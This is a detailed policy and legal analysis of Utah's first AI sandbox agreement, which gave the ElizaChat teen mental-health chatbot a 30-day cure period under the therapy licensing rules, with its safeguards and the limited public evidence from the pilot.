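# Utah's first AI sandbox agreement: the ElizaChat mental-health chatbot for teenagers

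## Utah's therapy licensing rules, its 2024 AI law and the company that applied

ElizaChat, made by a Utah startup of the same name, is a chatbot that schools can offer to teenage students who want to talk about their feelings, relationships and goals. On 2 December 2024 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office of AI Policy) announced an agreement with the company, the first under a state programme that relaxes a rule for firms while they test AI products. The rule in this case reserves mental health therapy for licensed people. If the chatbot provides therapy, the company has a 30-day "cure period" to correct the problem before it can be penalised. In return, the company must keep certain safeguards in place. The agreement's value to the company depends on how Utah defines therapy and on the penalties for practising it without a licence.

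### What Utah counts as therapy

Under the Utah Code's *Definitions* (2024) for the therapy professions, which took effect on 1 May 2024, the "practice of mental health therapy" means the treatment or prevention of mental illness, in person or remotely. It includes four activities:

- evaluating a person's mental health, mental illness or emotional disorder to professional standards;
- establishing a diagnosis by the written standards of the professions;
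- prescribing a plan to prevent or treat a mental illness or emotional disorder;
- professional intervention, including psychotherapy by established methods.

"Mental illness" here means a condition defined in a diagnostic manual that the professions generally recognise. The definition covers depression but not an ordinary quarrel with a friend. The boundary is harder to keep to in conversation. If a student types that she has felt hopeless for weeks and cannot sleep, sympathy and a suggestion to talk to a parent are probably safe replies. Telling her that her symptoms fit depression comes close to a diagnosis, and giving her a week-by-week programme to lift her mood comes close to a treatment plan.

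Utah counts fourteen categories of licensed professional as mental health therapists, including psychiatric nurses, psychologists, clinical social workers, and marriage and family therapists. The Utah Code's *General Provisions* for these professions allow only individuals with a suitable licence or an exemption to practise therapy. "Individual" means a natural person, so software cannot qualify. The exemptions for therapy cover people such as clergy acting as ministers, expert witnesses, and friends or relatives who give advice without pay. None obviously fits a company that supplies a chatbot to schools.

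An individual who practises therapy without a licence commits a third-degree felony. A company is more likely to face liability under the general licensing rules. The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2024) provisions forbid "any person" to practise a licensed profession without a licence, and in statutes that phrase usually includes companies. The provisions also impose strict liability in civil and administrative cases brought by the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses therapists, so the division need not prove that anyone meant to break the rule. This matters for chatbot makers because they cannot foresee every reply.

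The penalty section, as FindLaw (2025) reproduces it, makes unlicensed practice a class A misdemeanor unless another provision sets a different penalty. The division can also order the offender to stop and issue citations, with fines of up to $1,000 for a first offence, up to $2,000 for a second, and after that up to $2,000 for each day the offence continues. The first fines are small even for a startup. An order to stop, or any attempt to hold the people behind the product criminally responsible, would do more damage.

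In 2024 it was an open question whether a chatbot could "practise" therapy at all. "Diagnosing depression is a regulated activity," Zach Boyd, the mathematician who directs the Office of AI Policy, told Fierce Healthcare that July in *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. He said it was possible, "maybe even probable", that a company releasing a bot for that purpose would be practising without a licence.

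This was an official's reading of the law, and a company could contest it. The code defines "remotely" as real-time audio or visual interaction between individuals, which does not easily describe a teenager typing to a machine. The natural reply is that "in person or remotely" is meant to widen the definition, and that the substance of the exchange is what counts. This uncertainty would worry a small company with a product to launch.

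Utah LexGraph's *Mental Health Professional Practice Act* records that a 2025 amendment expanded the definition to include giving an opinion on the validity of someone's existing diagnosis, treating "interpersonal dysfunction", and presenting oneself as able to provide therapy. The amendment came after ElizaChat signed its agreement, but it brings the definition closer to covering products that coach people about their relationships or advertise clinical skill.

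### The 2024 AI Policy Act and its sandbox

According to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) page, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored SB 149, the bill that became the AI Policy Act, and the governor signed it on 13 March 2024. It took effect on 1 May.

Part of the bill tightens the law. A business that provides a licensed service must disclose prominently when a customer is dealing with generative AI, and the bill states that this duty does not allow anyone to provide a licensed service through AI without meeting the licensing requirements. A separate criminal provision allows a court to convict a person who intentionally causes a generative AI system to commit an offence. On its face, that lets prosecutors charge the people behind a chatbot.

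The other part creates the Office of AI Policy within Utah's Department of Commerce and puts it in charge of a sandbox, a supervised, time-limited programme in which a company may test a product while the state relaxes a rule. The sandbox's statutory name is the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. Its purposes are to study the risks and benefits of AI, encourage AI development in the state, evaluate current and proposed regulation, and recommend legislation. The office must report its findings to a legislative committee each year before 30 November.

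The sandbox works through regulatory mitigation agreements, which are contracts between a company, the office and the state agencies concerned. The 2024 text defines "regulatory mitigation" as a list of terms these contracts can set: when the company may have to compensate users, how long it has to fix a violation before penalties apply, any reduction in civil fines, and other terms fitted to the technology. Most of these terms concern the consequences of a violation. The Act also contemplates agreements that waive or modify a requirement, but the company must still meet every requirement not expressly changed or waived.

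To qualify, an applicant has to demonstrate five things to the office:

1. It has the technical expertise to develop and test the technology responsibly.
2. It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
3. The technology offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement.
4. It has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks.
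5. The scale, scope and duration of the test are suitably limited in light of risk assessments.

The third test is loose. It requires only "potential" benefits that "may" outweigh the risks, so an applicant can apply without evidence that its product works. That is defensible for a programme meant to gather evidence, but it makes the monitoring plan and the limits on the trial more important.

Every agreement must specify the limits on use (including the number and types of users and any geographic limits), the safeguards and the relief granted. The Office of AI Policy cannot grant relief alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the relevant agency, most often the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign before a pilot can go ahead. For a product that might drift into therapy, the regulator that could bring a case must therefore agree to the terms on which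 it will refrain from doing so.

Under the law's 2024 text, an agreement could last no more than 12 months. The company could request one 12-month extension, at least 30 days before the first period ended. It had to report immediately any incident that harmed consumers, breached privacy or involved unauthorised use of data. The office could remove a participant at any time and for any reason, and a participant that broke the law or its agreement could still face the usual civil and criminal penalties. Participation did not mean that the state had approved the product, and the state accepted no responsibility for losses arising from it.

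Those were the rules when ElizaChat signed. The Utah Legislature has since revised them through HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026. The Act now has different section numbers and some different duties.

| | 2024 text | After HB 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on agreements, eligibility and duration | 13-72-302, 13-72-303, 13-72-305 | 13-72-401, 13-72-402, 13-72-403 |
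| Maximum duration | 12 months plus one 12-month extension | 12 months plus two 12-month extensions |
| Signatories for the state | The office and relevant agencies | The office and the heads of relevant agencies or other government bodies |
| Required terms | Limits on use, safeguards, relief | The same, plus disclosures to consumers and reporting for audits |
| Audits by the office | Optional cybersecurity audits for higher-risk products | Regular audits of every participant |
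| Immediate incident reports | Required by 13-72-304 | 13-72-304 repealed; reporting depends on the agreement |

HB 320 also introduced the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and another public body settle how an existing law applies to an AI product. ElizaChat's difficulty in 2024 was partly that it was unclear what a rule covered. This kind of agreement looks well suited to such cases, but it did not exist when the company applied.

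The whole Act is temporary. As passed, SB 149 set its AI chapter to expire on 1 May 2025, five months after the state announced the ElizaChat agreement, although an agreement could last 12 months. The Utah Legislature (2025) then passed a bill from the same two sponsors that moved the date to 1 July 2027. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), a staff paper from April 2026, still gives that date and lists the Act among provisions that lapse without a committee review. The sandbox will end then unless legislators extend the Act in their 2027 session.

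### ElizaChat and its application

The Office of AI Policy opened on 8 July 2024 with an event in Salt Lake City. TechBuzz News (2024), a Utah technology outlet, reported that ElizaChat was the first company to apply for regulatory mitigation. The Lehi startup was founded in 2023 and had $1.5 million in seed money from investors it had not named. Its co-founder and chief executive, Dave Barney, spoke at the launch. He argued that demand for mental health services was outpacing supply and that the field was "ripe for technological disruption". He added that as a father he did not want "some random AI doing psychotherapy on my children" without assurance that it was done the right way.

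The word "psychotherapy" is awkward there, since it names an activity that the company had no licence to perform. Descriptions of the product have varied on this point. TechBuzz News called ElizaChat a "mental health provider for young people". The company prefers "coach", and when it announced a partnership with the Cook Center for Human Connection, a nonprofit that works with schools on mental health and suicide prevention, it described the chatbot as "a clinically trained mental health coach" that draws on positive psychology and complements professional care. The state's own *ElizaChat* page describes guided conversations that encourage healthy coping strategies, and states that the AI does not provide therapy. Under the licensing rules, what the chatbot tells a student matters more than what its makers call it.

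*ElizaChat Partners with the Cook Center for Human Connection*, the partnership announcement carried by edCircuit, gives the fullest account of how the product would reach students. Schools would make the chatbot available, and students could use it at any hour, on any device and in several languages to work through daily problems and learn to manage their emotions. Clinically trained professionals would regularly review the system, and serious cases would go to a human. The partners planned to start with a pilot in select schools and later expand across the country. Barney justified starting with teenagers by saying that 75% of lifelong mental health conditions develop during adolescence. If correct, that figure supports reaching people early, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot helps them.

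The office had reasons for making mental health its first subject. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, said at the launch that the department already licensed therapists and that chatbots had opened "regulatory gray areas" in that work. She asked which chatbot activities should need a licence, and what should protect the intimate information people type into them. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that mental health chatbots already existed and in some cases seemed ready for use, but were "really unreliable". They could answer in the middle of the night, when no therapist was free, and might cost less than a professional. They could also make mistakes that a licensed person would not, and therapists had warned Boyd that patients might form harmful attachments to them. The office was consulting hospital systems, small practices, companies, academics and patients about how to regulate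 the chatbots.

In the same interview, Boyd said of chatbots in licensed practice that the state was "not ready to authorize the use of these things" without clinical evidence that they worked. He was more open to ElizaChat. He expected the company to begin with a small group of teenagers in Utah's public schools and expand as it met safety standards, and he called the plan an "innovative experiment" that might be worth entertaining. The two positions are compatible only if ElizaChat stays outside licensed practice, acting as a coach that refers clinical problems to someone else.

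Talks between the office and the company continued through the autumn. The office also held public feedback sessions in October 2024 at the State Capitol and Salt Lake Community College. A press release published by TechBuzz News (2024) announced the deal on 2 December. Busse presented the deal as a way to foster innovation while keeping consumers safe, and Boyd credited the office with bringing the company and its regulators together. ElizaChat would first try the app with trusted testers, including the office's staff, before gradually adding more users.

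## What the agreement allowed ElizaChat to do

The agreement gives ElizaChat a 30-day cure period, which the press release published by TechBuzz News describes as time to correct conversations in which the app "inadvertently" strays into therapy. The period does not license the chatbot to provide therapy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, ElizaChat may also roll out the app in phases in participating school districts. The binding terms are in the signed contract, which the state links from its ElizaChat page.

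Other companies in the sandbox have since received broader permission. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and treat it with pre-approved topical medicines, so a diagnosis within those limits is lawful. If ElizaChat's chatbot diagnoses a student, the company still breaks the licensing rule, and the agreement changes only how the state responds. The relief also applies only if the company breaks the rule "inadvertently", so a company that deliberately built a course of treatment into its product could hardly claim it.

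### How the cure period works

The ordinary procedure, which FindLaw reproduces, starts with an investigation. If the Division of Professional Licensing concludes that someone practised without a licence and that discipline is appropriate, it must promptly issue a citation, try to negotiate a settlement or call the person to a hearing. The recipient of a citation has 20 days to contest it before it becomes final. The division may also send a notice instead of a citation, so it could always have let a first mistake pass with a warning. The agreement commits it to that leniency. The division gives up little by agreeing to this, because it has a year from the report of a violation to issue a citation.

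A conversation that meets the legal definition of therapy triggers the cure period, but someone has to recognise it as therapy. That might be a reviewer at the company, a parent who reads the exchange, or the division after a complaint. Neither the press release nor the state's summary specifies who decides. The definition is open to argument, so the company and the division could disagree about whether a lapse occurred.

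Neither document specifies when the 30 days start. If the period ran from the conversation, it could end before anyone noticed the problem. Starting it when the company discovers the problem would avoid this, but would favour a company that rarely checked. Starting it with a written notice from the division would give both sides a provable date, but the division would first have to learn of the conversation.

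It is also unclear what counts as a correction. The company cannot take back a diagnosis, but it can end the conversation, tell the student that the chatbot should not have offered one, and change the software so that similar questions get a different answer. The software change may only make lapses rarer, because generative AI can answer the same question in different ways. Suppose the company adjusts the chatbot on day 10 and another student receives a diagnosis on day 40. That could be a failed correction or a new lapse with its own 30-day correction period. If each lapse counted as new, the company could repeat the same kind of mistake until the agreement expired or the state ended it.

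According to TechBuzz News, if the app strays into a conversation that only a licensed therapist could lawfully lead, ElizaChat must also connect the student with one and provide the support needed to limit any effects. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement for families. Its value depends on who pays the therapist, how soon the student gets an appointment, and whether a parent has to agree, but these details are missing from the release. Either giving a student a phone number or paying for an appointment that week could count as "connecting" her with a therapist.

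If the company fails to correct the problem within the 30 days, it probably loses its protection and the division can proceed as usual. The public descriptions mention no special penalty. The division might also be able to halt the chatbot during the 30 days. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as currently amended, describes a cure period as running "before penalties may be assessed", and while a fine is clearly a penalty, an order to stop may not be. The Office of AI Policy could also end the agreement, after which the licensing rule would apply as it did before.

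Chatbot companies have most reason to fear an order to stop, and regulators elsewhere have sought one. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had practised medicine unlawfully. According to the National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), the board wants a court to bar the company from offering characters that claim to be health care professionals. ElizaChat's position is different because it presents its product as a coach, but the case shows that a licensing board may be willing to act against software.

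### What the relief leaves in force

ElizaChat's agreement is better described as a delay in penalties from one regulator than as a limit on liability. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes the sandbox as a way to test new technology "with limited liability", but liability usually includes having to compensate the people a company harms, and the agreement does not restrict that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that its agreements "apply strictly to state administrative enforcement" and "do not grant a liability shield". The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* adds that all other legal duties stay in force.

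Consumer protection law still applies to ElizaChat, as the press release expressly mentions. If the company made false claims about what its chatbot could do, the state could act on them without having to decide whether any conversation amounted to therapy. Privacy law also still applies, and the state's FAQ mentions health privacy law in particular. Health privacy law may not cover a coaching app in a school, however, and the agreement does not change whether it does.

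Criminal law also applies. The sandbox law does not require Utah's prosecutors to sign the agreement, and relief limited to administrative enforcement would not stop them from bringing a charge. A prosecutor might still hesitate to charge a company that was correcting a lapse under a contract with the state.

Families can still sue, for instance for negligence. ElizaChat might cite the agreement as evidence that it had taken care, but under the sandbox law participation is not an endorsement, which weakens that argument. A larger problem is that a family that won might not be able to collect, since the company's seed money might not cover a serious injury. In its AI prescribing pilots, Utah requires companies to carry insurance against clinical risks or set money aside, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their user terms. The public descriptions of ElizaChat's agreement mention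 neither condition.

Schools get no relief, because an agreement covers only one named company. The Utah Code also prohibits aiding or abetting another person's violation of the licensing rules. A case against a school district for offering the app seems unlikely, but a cautious district would ask its lawyers about the risk before signing up.

### Four invented conversations

The conversations below are invented. They test the relief against the definition of therapy in the Utah Code that applied when ElizaChat signed.

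A student who has shouted at her mother over a missed curfew asks the chatbot how to make peace, and it suggests waiting until they are both calm and then apologising. This neither treats nor prevents a mental illness, so the licensing rule does not apply and there is no violation to cure. The advice could still send the student back into danger if her mother is violent, but the licensing rule does not cover that risk. The rule might apply if the chatbot spent months working on the relationship, since the 2025 amendment added the treatment of "interpersonal dysfunction" to the definition.

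Another student writes that he has felt low for six weeks and asks whether this is depression, and the chatbot says yes. The rule almost certainly applies, because the chatbot has told him he has a recognised mental illness. A lawyer for the company could object that the code refers to diagnosis "in accordance with established written standards", and that a bare yes follows no standard. That reading would penalise only careful diagnoses, so a court would probably reject it. A prompt correction could help a good deal. A therapist could assess the student and confirm or withdraw the diagnosis, and if he is depressed he might get care he would not have sought on his own. A mistaken "no" would be harder to put right, since a reassured student has less reason to look for help.

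Suppose a student has panic attacks in class, and over several evenings the chatbot has him run on the spot until his heart races, so that he learns to fear the sensation less. Therapists use exercises like this to treat panic disorder, and a programme of them looks like both a treatment plan and an established method of psychotherapy, so the rule very likely applies. It probably would not apply if the chatbot had only suggested slow breathing before an exam.

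Utah's legislators later made a related distinction in HB 452, the state's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains that the law excludes technology that provides only scripted output, such as guided meditations. The exclusion does not settle what counts as therapy under the licensing rules, but it suggests that legislators worried less about fixed exercises than about open-ended conversations. For the student with panic attacks, a correction within 30 days could work fairly well, because the programme takes time and the company could interrupt it, remove the exercise and refer him to a therapist. If the exercise had already made his attacks worse, he would need the therapist sooner.

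In the last conversation, a student asking about homework mentions that she has been thinking about suicide. Whether the licensing rule applies depends on the chatbot's reply. Urging her to speak to an adult, and alerting one, is not therapy on any ordinary reading. Asking whether she has a plan and judging how much danger she is in comes closer to a professional evaluation. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists "built-in risk assessments" among the pilot's protections, so a safeguard the state wants may come close to licensed work. The cure period helps here because it gives the company less reason to make the chatbot avoid the subject.

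A chatbot that missed a student's remark and carried on with the homework would probably break no licensing rule, although that would be the most dangerous reply. A correction weeks later would come too late for a student who needs help that night. She depends on immediate escalation to a trusted adult, a professional or an emergency service.

### Can a company cure harm to a child?

Cure periods suit violations that a company can fully reverse, such as a missing notice or a late filing. The main objection to ElizaChat's agreement is that harm to a teenager may not be reversible, so the company could avoid a penalty while the student lived with the consequences. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The case did not involve ElizaChat, and the order of events does not prove that chatbots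 caused her death, but it is the kind of irreversible outcome that critics have in mind.

The state's own guidance partly supports the objection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer could do great harm that would be hard to undo. By that standard, a chatbot for teenagers in distress was a difficult choice for a first agreement.

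One reply is that the rule was vague. If Busse was still asking in July 2024 which chatbot activities needed a licence, a startup could hardly have known. Because liability is strict, good faith is also no defence in a case brought by the division. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that unclear regulation worried companies trying to act responsibly. If those companies stay out, teenagers can still talk to chatbots from firms that never consulted a regulator.

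This argument for some relief is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many careful firms the uncertainty has kept away. ElizaChat had raised money and begun developing its product before it had an agreement. Vagueness is also a good reason for patience with only some lapses, such as a coaching conversation that drifts towards treatment. The press release applies the same 30 days when a chatbot tells a student that he has depression, even though Boyd had already called that a regulated activity.

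Defenders can also point to other legal remedies. Attorneys general in eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's impact on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Such cases can deter a company that expects to pay, but like a cure, they come too late for a child who has already been harmed.

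The ordinary licensing penalty, a small fine, would not undo the harm or help the student either. The agreement requires the company to find her a therapist, so it could be better for her than ordinary enforcement. It does weaken deterrence somewhat, but with fines this small, how much depends largely on whether the division can still order the company to stop during the 30 days. The student also benefits only if someone reviews the conversation and notices the lapse, since the company cannot otherwise know to refer her.

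## The safeguards required and what is known of the pilot

ElizaChat accepted a set of safeguards, partly so that someone would notice if the chatbot strayed into therapy or a student was in danger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists most of them on its ElizaChat page, and the press release in TechBuzz News and the company's announcement in edCircuit add some details. The table compares the safeguards described publicly with what an outsider could check. The signed contract may be more exact than these descriptions.

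| Safeguard | Public description | Measurable standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Built into the chat, to identify distress | No detection or false-alarm rate |
| Escalation | Immediate, to trusted adults, in high-risk situations | Partly: "immediate" has no time limit, and "high-risk" no definition |
| Disclosure | Clear notice of AI use and its limitations | No wording or timing |
| Parental consent | Required | Yes, though the form of consent is unspecified |
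| Topic limits | "Topical guardrails" | No list of topics |
| Data protection | "Robust" privacy, anonymisation and security | No technical standard; the company promises to follow two federal privacy laws |
| Phased rollout | Trusted testers first, then gradual expansion | No numbers or conditions for expanding |
| Reporting | Regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes | No schedule or list of measures |

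### How the safeguards are meant to work

The chatbot has to recognise distress before anyone can act on it. It could scan each message for signs of danger, ask the student direct questions, or do both. "I want to die" is easy to catch, but the signs are much harder to catch when a student mentions giving away her guitar and a week later asks who would look after her dog, because each message looks harmless by itself.

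The state could not have adopted an existing industry standard for this. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance on AI, was still asking how developers can tell who needs help. It proposed that cross-industry guidance on mental health start with suicide and self-injury.

The Utah pilot is partly meant to test how well the chatbot identifies risks and how reliably it escalates them. Students therefore depend on its risk assessment before the state knows whether it works. This is hard to avoid in a trial, and it is a good reason to begin with few users.

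High-risk conversations should then go to a trusted adult at once, and the company's announcement also mentions law enforcement, "as necessary". However, a counsellor who is sent a message at 2 a.m. may not read it until school opens. A parent is the natural person to call for most students, but could be the worst choice for a student whose parent hits her.

A company also has some reason to escalate less, since a school that tires of alerts may cancel its contract. According to its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes the agreements for its clinical pilots so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. No such term appears in the public descriptions of ElizaChat's agreement.

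Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to define precisely, and the Utah Legislature (2025) has since done so in HB 452. The law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user can access its features, at the start of any interaction after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. A tester could check all three in an afternoon. But the most important thing for a teenager to know may be that the chatbot can alert an adult. The state's summary lists disclosures about "AI use and limitations", which may or may not cover that.

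Parental consent is also easy to verify, because a school either has it or does not. It gives families a say before a child starts confiding in software, but it may exclude the students who most want to talk outside the family, if they would have to explain to a parent why they want the app.

The limits on topics seem meant to keep the chatbot away from diagnosis and treatment, and the company describes them as a way to avoid "unfruitful or unsupportive conversations". If the chatbot refused every message about self-harm, it could harm a student by shutting her out just when she had decided to mention it, so the limits have to work together with escalation.

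The state promises anonymisation, but alerting an adult about a student requires knowing who the student is. The likely solution is to keep names in the working system and remove them from what the company sends to the state. The office's FAQ says participants' reports cover how a tool performed and do not include identifiable patient records.

The company also promises to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and FERPA, the federal law on student records. FERPA generally lets parents inspect the education records of a child under 18. If a chat transcript counted as an education record, a parent could ask to read it, and students would need to know that before using the chatbot.

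Trusted testers, such as the office's staff, go first. They can find many bad replies by posing as troubled students, but adults may not write as a frightened 14-year-old would. Neither Boyd nor the press release specified the safety standards the product had to meet before more students could use it, whereas some later Utah agreements set numerical thresholds for moving to the next phase.

Finally, ElizaChat must report regularly to the state, and both the Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing oversee the pilot. Reports to the office may include measures of safety, efficacy and equity. Boyd and two colleagues described the reporting to the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, which was studying how to regulate legal services. The committee's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that ElizaChat's reports had focused on how effective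 the guardrails were and where they might need adjusting.

The office had only five full-time staff in January 2026, so it probably relies heavily on what companies tell it. An independent audit would help, and in 2024 the office proposed third-party safety audits for developers of chatbots that are more clinical. The public list of ElizaChat's safeguards does not include an audit.

### An illustrative example of escalation

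All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 students use the chatbot and 30 of them are at serious risk. The system flags 90% of those 30 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 970. It correctly flags 27 students, misses 3 and raises about 49 false alarms. Staff receive about 76 alerts, and only 36% of them concern a student at serious risk.

The system looks accurate and still produces more false alarms than true ones, because students who are not at serious risk greatly outnumber those who are. The company can change the balance by making the system more or less sensitive, but it then trades one kind of error for the other:

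| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of those at risk, 5% of the rest | 27 | 3 | About 49 | 36% |
| Stricter: 70% and 1% | 21 | 9 | About 10 | 68% |
| More sensitive: 97% and 15% | About 29 | About 1 | About 146 | 17% |

A school might prefer the stricter setting because its counsellors could keep up, but six more students at serious risk would go unnoticed. A promise to "identify distress" means little without both error rates, because a company could identify every distressed student by flagging all students.

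A counsellor who spent an hour on each of the 76 alerts would need about two working weeks. Whether a school can manage that depends on the period the error rates cover. If they cover a whole school year, staff would receive roughly two alerts a week. If they cover a single week, staff would receive 76 every week and would soon start skimming them. Somebody would also have to be on call at night and during holidays, since students can use the chatbot at any hour.

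The_proportion of students truly at risk affects how many alerts are correct as much as the software does. OpenAI has published a real figure for a very different group, ChatGPT users. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 0.15% of them have conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Among 1,000 students, that would be one or two. With the same error rates, the system would still raise about 50 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of alerts would be correct. The share of users showing such signs would probably be higher in an app that invites students to talk about their feelings, and OpenAI's figure leaves out people who only hint at what they intend.

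False alarms also affect whether students trust the chatbot. KSL's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI for mental health* covers a national study in which most of the young people who had used AI for mental-health advice had told nobody. Privacy may well be part of the appeal. A student who vents about an exam and then finds the counsellor at her classroom door could feel betrayed, and might take her next problem to a chatbot her school does not supervise. Her friends might do the same once they heard about it.

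A false alarm can still do some good, because a student who is not at serious risk may be glad that someone asked. Much depends on the first response. A quiet word from a counsellor who has read the conversation does the student little harm, while a police visit to her home could frighten the whole family. Teachers and parents of the three students the system misses may pay less attention to the signs they can see for themselves if they assume that the chatbot would have raised an alert.

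### Evidence on chatbots and teenagers in crisis

Evidence from other chatbots gives reason for caution but does not supply the error rates that the example needs. Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm Lab's risk assessment *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) concluded that AI cannot assess how severe a crisis is, recognise warning signs or exercise therapeutic judgement. It also found that chatbots tend to agree with a user's distorted thinking. It reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship and emotional support, and that the deaths of at least four teenagers and two young adults have been linked to AI conversations about mental health.

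The conclusion that AI "cannot" recognise warning signs is too strong if it includes explicit ones. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users express suicidal intent, which it could hardly have done without some way of recognising it in their messages. The criticism is more convincing for indirect signs, such as the guitar and the dog, and for judging how urgent a case is. It also concerns chatbots in general as they were a year ago, before several new generations of models, and ElizaChat may perform better or worse. A link between a chatbot and a death does not establish that the chatbot caused it.

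The wider evidence is also limited, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The report describes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional and relational harm, but little evidence of causation across the population. It adds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. A supervised pilot in schools could help fill that gap if the state published what it learned.

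### What is public about the pilot

No results from the Utah pilot are public. On its ElizaChat page, the state refers to "participating school districts" without naming them, and the company's announcement mentions only "select schools". Neither gives the number of students, conversations, escalations or lapses into therapy. The law required ElizaChat to report harmful incidents to the office immediately, but the state's page does not show whether any occurred.

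The only enrolment figure comes from a pilot in Illinois, outside the Utah agreement. The Record North Shore (2025) reported that District 112 in Highland Park offered ElizaChat to about 200 students aged 13 and 14, who could log in with school email addresses. By 24 April 2025, 10 students had signed up. The district had been looking for ways to detect problems early and respond quickly, which the shooting at the town's Fourth of July parade in 2022 had made more urgent.

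That is 5% of those eligible, and the figure is from early in the pilot. Students may have had no interest, parents may have hesitated, or the district may have only just begun to publicise the app. Ten users are also too few to test escalation, because if 3% were at serious risk, as in the invented example, the expected number would be less than one. By October 2025, Illinois had banned using AI to treat mental health, according to Fortune (2025), although a product that only offers coaching might fall outside such a ban.

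About a year after Utah's AI policy office began work, Boyd said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and communicating about safety and compliance. He described this as educational for the office but gave no figures. His statement and the account he and his colleagues gave the court committee in January 2026 are reasonable evidence that the company has been reporting, but they do not show what the reports contained.

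The Utah Office of AI Policy's reports to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee are the most likely source of findings. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists the ElizaChat agreement among the year's achievements, but it came too early to include results. It also mentions a contract with the Utah State Board of Education and "a sense of safety for school districts to move forward", which suggests that the office saw reassuring schools as part of the agreement's value.

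The next report was due by 30 November 2025, when the pilot could have had almost a year of data. The Utah Legislature's *Draft Minutes* (2025) for the committee's 19 November meeting record no presentation by the office. The office may have reported in writing or at another meeting.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* page now marks the office's study of mental health as complete and lists its outcomes as HB 452 and a best-practice guide for mental health providers. Both followed wide consultation, as did a paper on regulating mental-health chatbots by Boyd and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy. The SCI Institute, a research institute at the University of Utah, says the paper synthesizes lessons from a statewide review involving clinicians, technologists, regulators and people with experience of mental illness. None of this work was a trial of ElizaChat, though it may have produced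 good policy.

The office has been more open about another pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. It published an update after about three months of use. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the company had filed two monthly reports, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and a doctor or other licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It attributed the update to "significant public attention" on the pilot, which may explain why ElizaChat has had no similar update.

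The Utah Office of AI Policy now asks companies with healthcare products for monthly data, a public report or announcement each quarter, and an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. It is unclear whether any of these requests applied to ElizaChat, which signed in 2024 and presents its product as coaching. If the annual deadline applied, the company's report was due around the start of November 2025. Anyone can request unpublished documents under Utah's public records law, although companies can ask for confidential business information to be protected.

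It is also unclear whether the state extended the agreement. If the 12-month demonstration period, during which the relief is in force, began when the state announced the deal, it would end in early December 2025, or in early December 2026 with an extension. HB 320 now allows a second extension. The state's ElizaChat page still describes the pilot in the present tense but gives no dates, and it is not clear from the office's remarks in January 2026 whether the agreement was still in force.

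A news release carried by Utah Policy cites "the success of companies like ElizaChat" as evidence that Utah's programme is effective, but gives no measure of that success. "Success" may mean only that ElizaChat secured an agreement. There is also no public evidence that the pilot failed or that the chatbot harmed a student.

### Boyd's call for clinical evidence

Boyd called for clinical evidence in July 2024, five months before the state announced the agreement. He told Fierce Healthcare that anyone wanting to use a mental-health chatbot in a regulated profession would have to show the state that it worked with acceptable reliability. He also suggested benchmarks that would remain useful as the technology changed. No clinical evidence for ElizaChat from before or after the agreement is public. In its 2024 report, the office described the technology as "promising, but not proven or mature".

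Boyd's condition applied to chatbots in licensed practice, so he did not clearly break his word. In its 2024 report, the office similarly described apps that offer "general mental health support" as not its primary concern. It was more concerned about apps that take on work now done by licensed people.

But ElizaChat needed relief because its chatbot might cross that line, and the state expects the chatbot to identify teenagers at serious risk. Mistakes in identifying them can be as dangerous as mistakes in therapy. The state could reasonably have asked for evidence of how often the chatbot missed such students before any of them relied on it. It may have done so privately, since the law required ElizaChat to present a plan for monitoring and minimising risks.

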